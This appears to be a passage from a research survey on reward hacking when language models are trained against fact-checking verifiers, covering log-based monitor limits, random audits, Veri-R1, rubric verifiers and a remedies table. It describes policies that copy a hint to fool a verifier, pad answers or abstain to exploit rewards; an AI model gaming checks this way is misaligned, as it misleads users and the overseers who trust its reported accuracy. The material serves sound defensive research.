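The proof about logs compares two possible worlds, one where every answer the verifier accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training leaves the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and updates. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same result in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

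This limits what can be guaranteed, but a monitor can still succeed if it has information from outside the logs. Anyone reading the logs can tell that "Thought process:" does not solve a mathematics problem, but they would need outside knowledge to tell that a lighthouse opened in 1871, not 1817.

### Correcting training with audits

Audits, which check whether accepted answers are correct, can supply the missing information. Developers can audit a verifier before training. Arunkumar and colleagues did this, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends it, but the policy may later produce errors that the early test did not contain. Moya and colleagues audited answers during training and used the results to change the updates.

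The method estimates which parameter change would make the audited errors more likely, removes any part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and then moves the policy in the opposite direction. Reducing accepted errors should then increase correct answers by the same amount. If the auditor checks a random quarter of accepted answers, each error found counts four times, so the estimate is right on average.

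The team tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following rules in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits in the answer. Each prompt also included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that would fail. Each run then used 320 answers, and the table shows averages over five runs.

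| Training | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | none |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | none |
| GRPO, every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Without audits, the policy learned to copy the hint almost every time, but with only 72 audits it learned the task. Auditing half of the accepted answers gave 93.9%, slightly less than auditing a quarter, so the exact rate mattered little here. A simpler correction that did not protect the acceptance rate eventually did equally well (98.4% with full auditing), but the policy learned more slowly. After five rounds, it was 65.6% correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0% under the correction that protected the acceptance rate.

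Claims would be harder to audit than digits. Moya and colleagues had exact labels and a verifier that never rejected a correct answer, while claim verifiers reject many correct claims. An auditor who uses the same search engine as the verifier may repeat its mistakes, and OpenAI's comparison suggests that human reviewers miss errors too. The policy in the digit task could also produce the right answer about 30% of the time already. If a policy has never learned a fact, such as who kept the lighthouse at Carrow Head, audits can at best teach it to leave the name out.

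At Min and colleagues' figure of $4 per answer, 72 audits would cost $288, but auditing a quarter of 800 accepted answers at every training step would cost $800 per step. Using audits only to measure the share of accepted claims that are false is cheaper. If that share is 20%, a random sample of 200 claims estimates it with a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a large rise.

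### Paying a verifier for its evidence

Another approach is to build a verifier with fewer errors to exploit. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train the verifier itself. The model searches up to three times, cites its evidence, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Its reward is

$$R = 2w \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}] + \frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E \cup E^*|} + \mathbb{1}[\text{correct format}],$$

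where $E$ is the evidence that the model cites and $E^*$ is the evidence that annotators marked as correct. For supported and refuted claims, the weight $w$ is 1 if the model found all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the claim is that Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1871 and was the first on the coast with electric light, and each half needs its own sentence as evidence. A model that finds only the first sentence and guesses "supported" has the right verdict but only half the evidence, so the weight $w$ is 0 and the model earns 1.5. Without the weight it would earn 3.5, close to the 4 for a correct verdict with all the evidence.

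The weight prevented a shortcut during training. Without it, the share of answers in which one model found all the evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps, even though the second term of the reward still rewarded evidence. With the full reward, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right verdict with exactly the right evidence on 49.1% of FEVER claims, up from 19.0%. Its verdict accuracy rose much less, from 62.8% to 69.6%.

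The main drawback is that every training claim needs marked evidence. He et al. kept only claims that GPT-4o had judged perfectly when given the evidence, about 70% of the total, which probably removed many difficult ones. They also searched a fixed local collection, so the results may not carry over to the open web.

Veri-R1's own training reward has a weakness, because a correct verdict of "not enough information" earns full credit without any evidence. A model that has found half the evidence or less gets no credit for correctly answering "supported", so it does better to abstain. On the SciFact claims, the success rate rose from 63.7% to 90.3% for claims that lacked enough information, but only from 2.1% to 11.4% for supported claims and from 2.5% to 14.8% for refuted ones. The test was also easier for the first group because it did not require complete evidence. If used as a training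 reward, a verifier that abstains too often would have the same effect as a search that finds nothing. No one appears to have tested this by training a policy against Veri-R1.

### Checking for facts the answer should contain

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, reverse the direction of the check. Before training, their system searches for pages about each question and extracts the facts that a good answer should contain. The verifier then looks for those facts in the answer. If fact $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the answer states it, 0.5 when it states part of it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

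$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This removes the incentive to pad an answer with irrelevant facts, because only facts on the list are rewarded. It also avoids a new web search for every claim. The team trained a four-billion-parameter verifier to reproduce a larger model's verdicts. Its average F1 score on a validation set was 0.72, compared with 0.58 before training and 0.74 for a model with 235 billion parameters. On long research reports, the scores were 0.57, 0.42 and 0.61, in the same order. These scores measure agreement with the larger model's labels, so any mistake the small verifier copied from that model would count as correct.

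The lists take one to two hours per question to build. A project with 4,000 prompts, about as many as Meta used, would need at least 4,000 hours of processing, although many computers could share the work.

The new weakness is that the verifier doesn't penalize false claims outside the list. If the list contains the lighthouse's opening date and height, an answer that gives both correctly gets full marks, even if it also includes an invented keeper called Samuel Pell. The verifier also checks each paragraph separately and keeps the best result for each fact, so an answer could give the opening date as 1871 in one paragraph and 1817 in another without losing marks.

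Ma and colleagues have not yet used their verifier in reinforcement learning, but the Scale AI experiments suggest what might happen if they did. In those experiments, about 90% of the weight in the lists of criteria rewarded an answer for including something. Even with the stronger judge, the trained medical policy gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness on a seven-point scale.

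### Replacing live search with what the model knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, addresses invented claims and omitted facts without any search during training. The base model first answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims in those answers against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small model to score a claim's truthfulness without looking anything up.

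During training, the reward combines how much of the checklist the answer covers, its accuracy on those items, and the average truthfulness score of all its claims. Smaller terms account for quality, length and format. The table shows how the main parts affected a 14-billion-parameter model. The win rate compares its answers with the base model's.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall on LongWiki | Win rate on LongFact |
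|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Rewarding only truthfulness produced the usual cautious policy, while rewarding only the checklist produced full answers that were hardly more accurate. Combining the two rewards gave most of the gain in accuracy without the loss of detail. The combined reward did not include FActScore, so the gain does not come from training and testing on the same verifier, though the reward and FActScore both rely on Wikipedia.

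Calculating the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took another 20 hours, but developers can reuse both in later runs.

The drawback is that the reward reflects what the base model already knew. The Baidu team acknowledges that the method cannot teach the base model new facts and could reinforce its errors, though checking claims against Wikipedia reduces that risk. The truthfulness model also never trained on claims that Wikipedia could not settle, such as one naming the first keeper at Carrow Head, so its scores for them are guesses that nothing during training would correct. If the policy begins to write claims unlike those of the base model, the truthfulness model may become less reliable on ordinary subjects too.

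### Remedies and where researchers tested them

"Outside training" in the last column means that researchers tested the remedy on fixed claims or answers and trained no policy against it.

| Weakness | Remedy | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ranks worse answers above better ones | Audit before training, by Arunkumar and colleagues | In training, on access-control rules |
| Judge credits points that an answer does not make | Stronger judge, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | In training, on lists of criteria |
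| Verifier accepts wrong answers that the logs cannot reveal | Random audits, by Moya and colleagues | In training, on a digit task |
| Answer passes the check without doing the task | IntentCheck, by Guo and colleagues | In training, on instruction following |
| Judge accepts empty text | Fine-tuning the judge to reject it | In training, on tasks without search |
| Padding with true but irrelevant facts | Comparison with a reference answer, in the Meta project | In training, with a claim verifier |
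| Padding that dilutes false claims | All-or-nothing contradiction-based reward, in Binary RAR | In training, with a claim verifier |
| Citations that do not support their claims | Entailment check on every cited claim, in MedAgent-R1 | In training, on medical questions |
| Accurate answers that leave out too much | Checklist and truthfulness model, in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* | In training, without live search |
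| Correct verdict without the evidence for it | Evidence weight, by He and colleagues | In training the verifier, but no policy |
| Costly checks that reward irrelevant claims | List of required facts, by Ma and colleagues | Outside training |
| Verdict contradicts the judge's own reading | Validation rules, by Pavlíček and colleagues | Outside training |
| Page only quotes the false claim | Second evidence check, in CoVer | Outside training |
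| Repeated text looks like independent confirmation | Prompting and fine-tuning, by Schuster and colleagues | Outside training |
| Correct number attached to the wrong item or year | Labelled company data, in VeriFin | Outside training |
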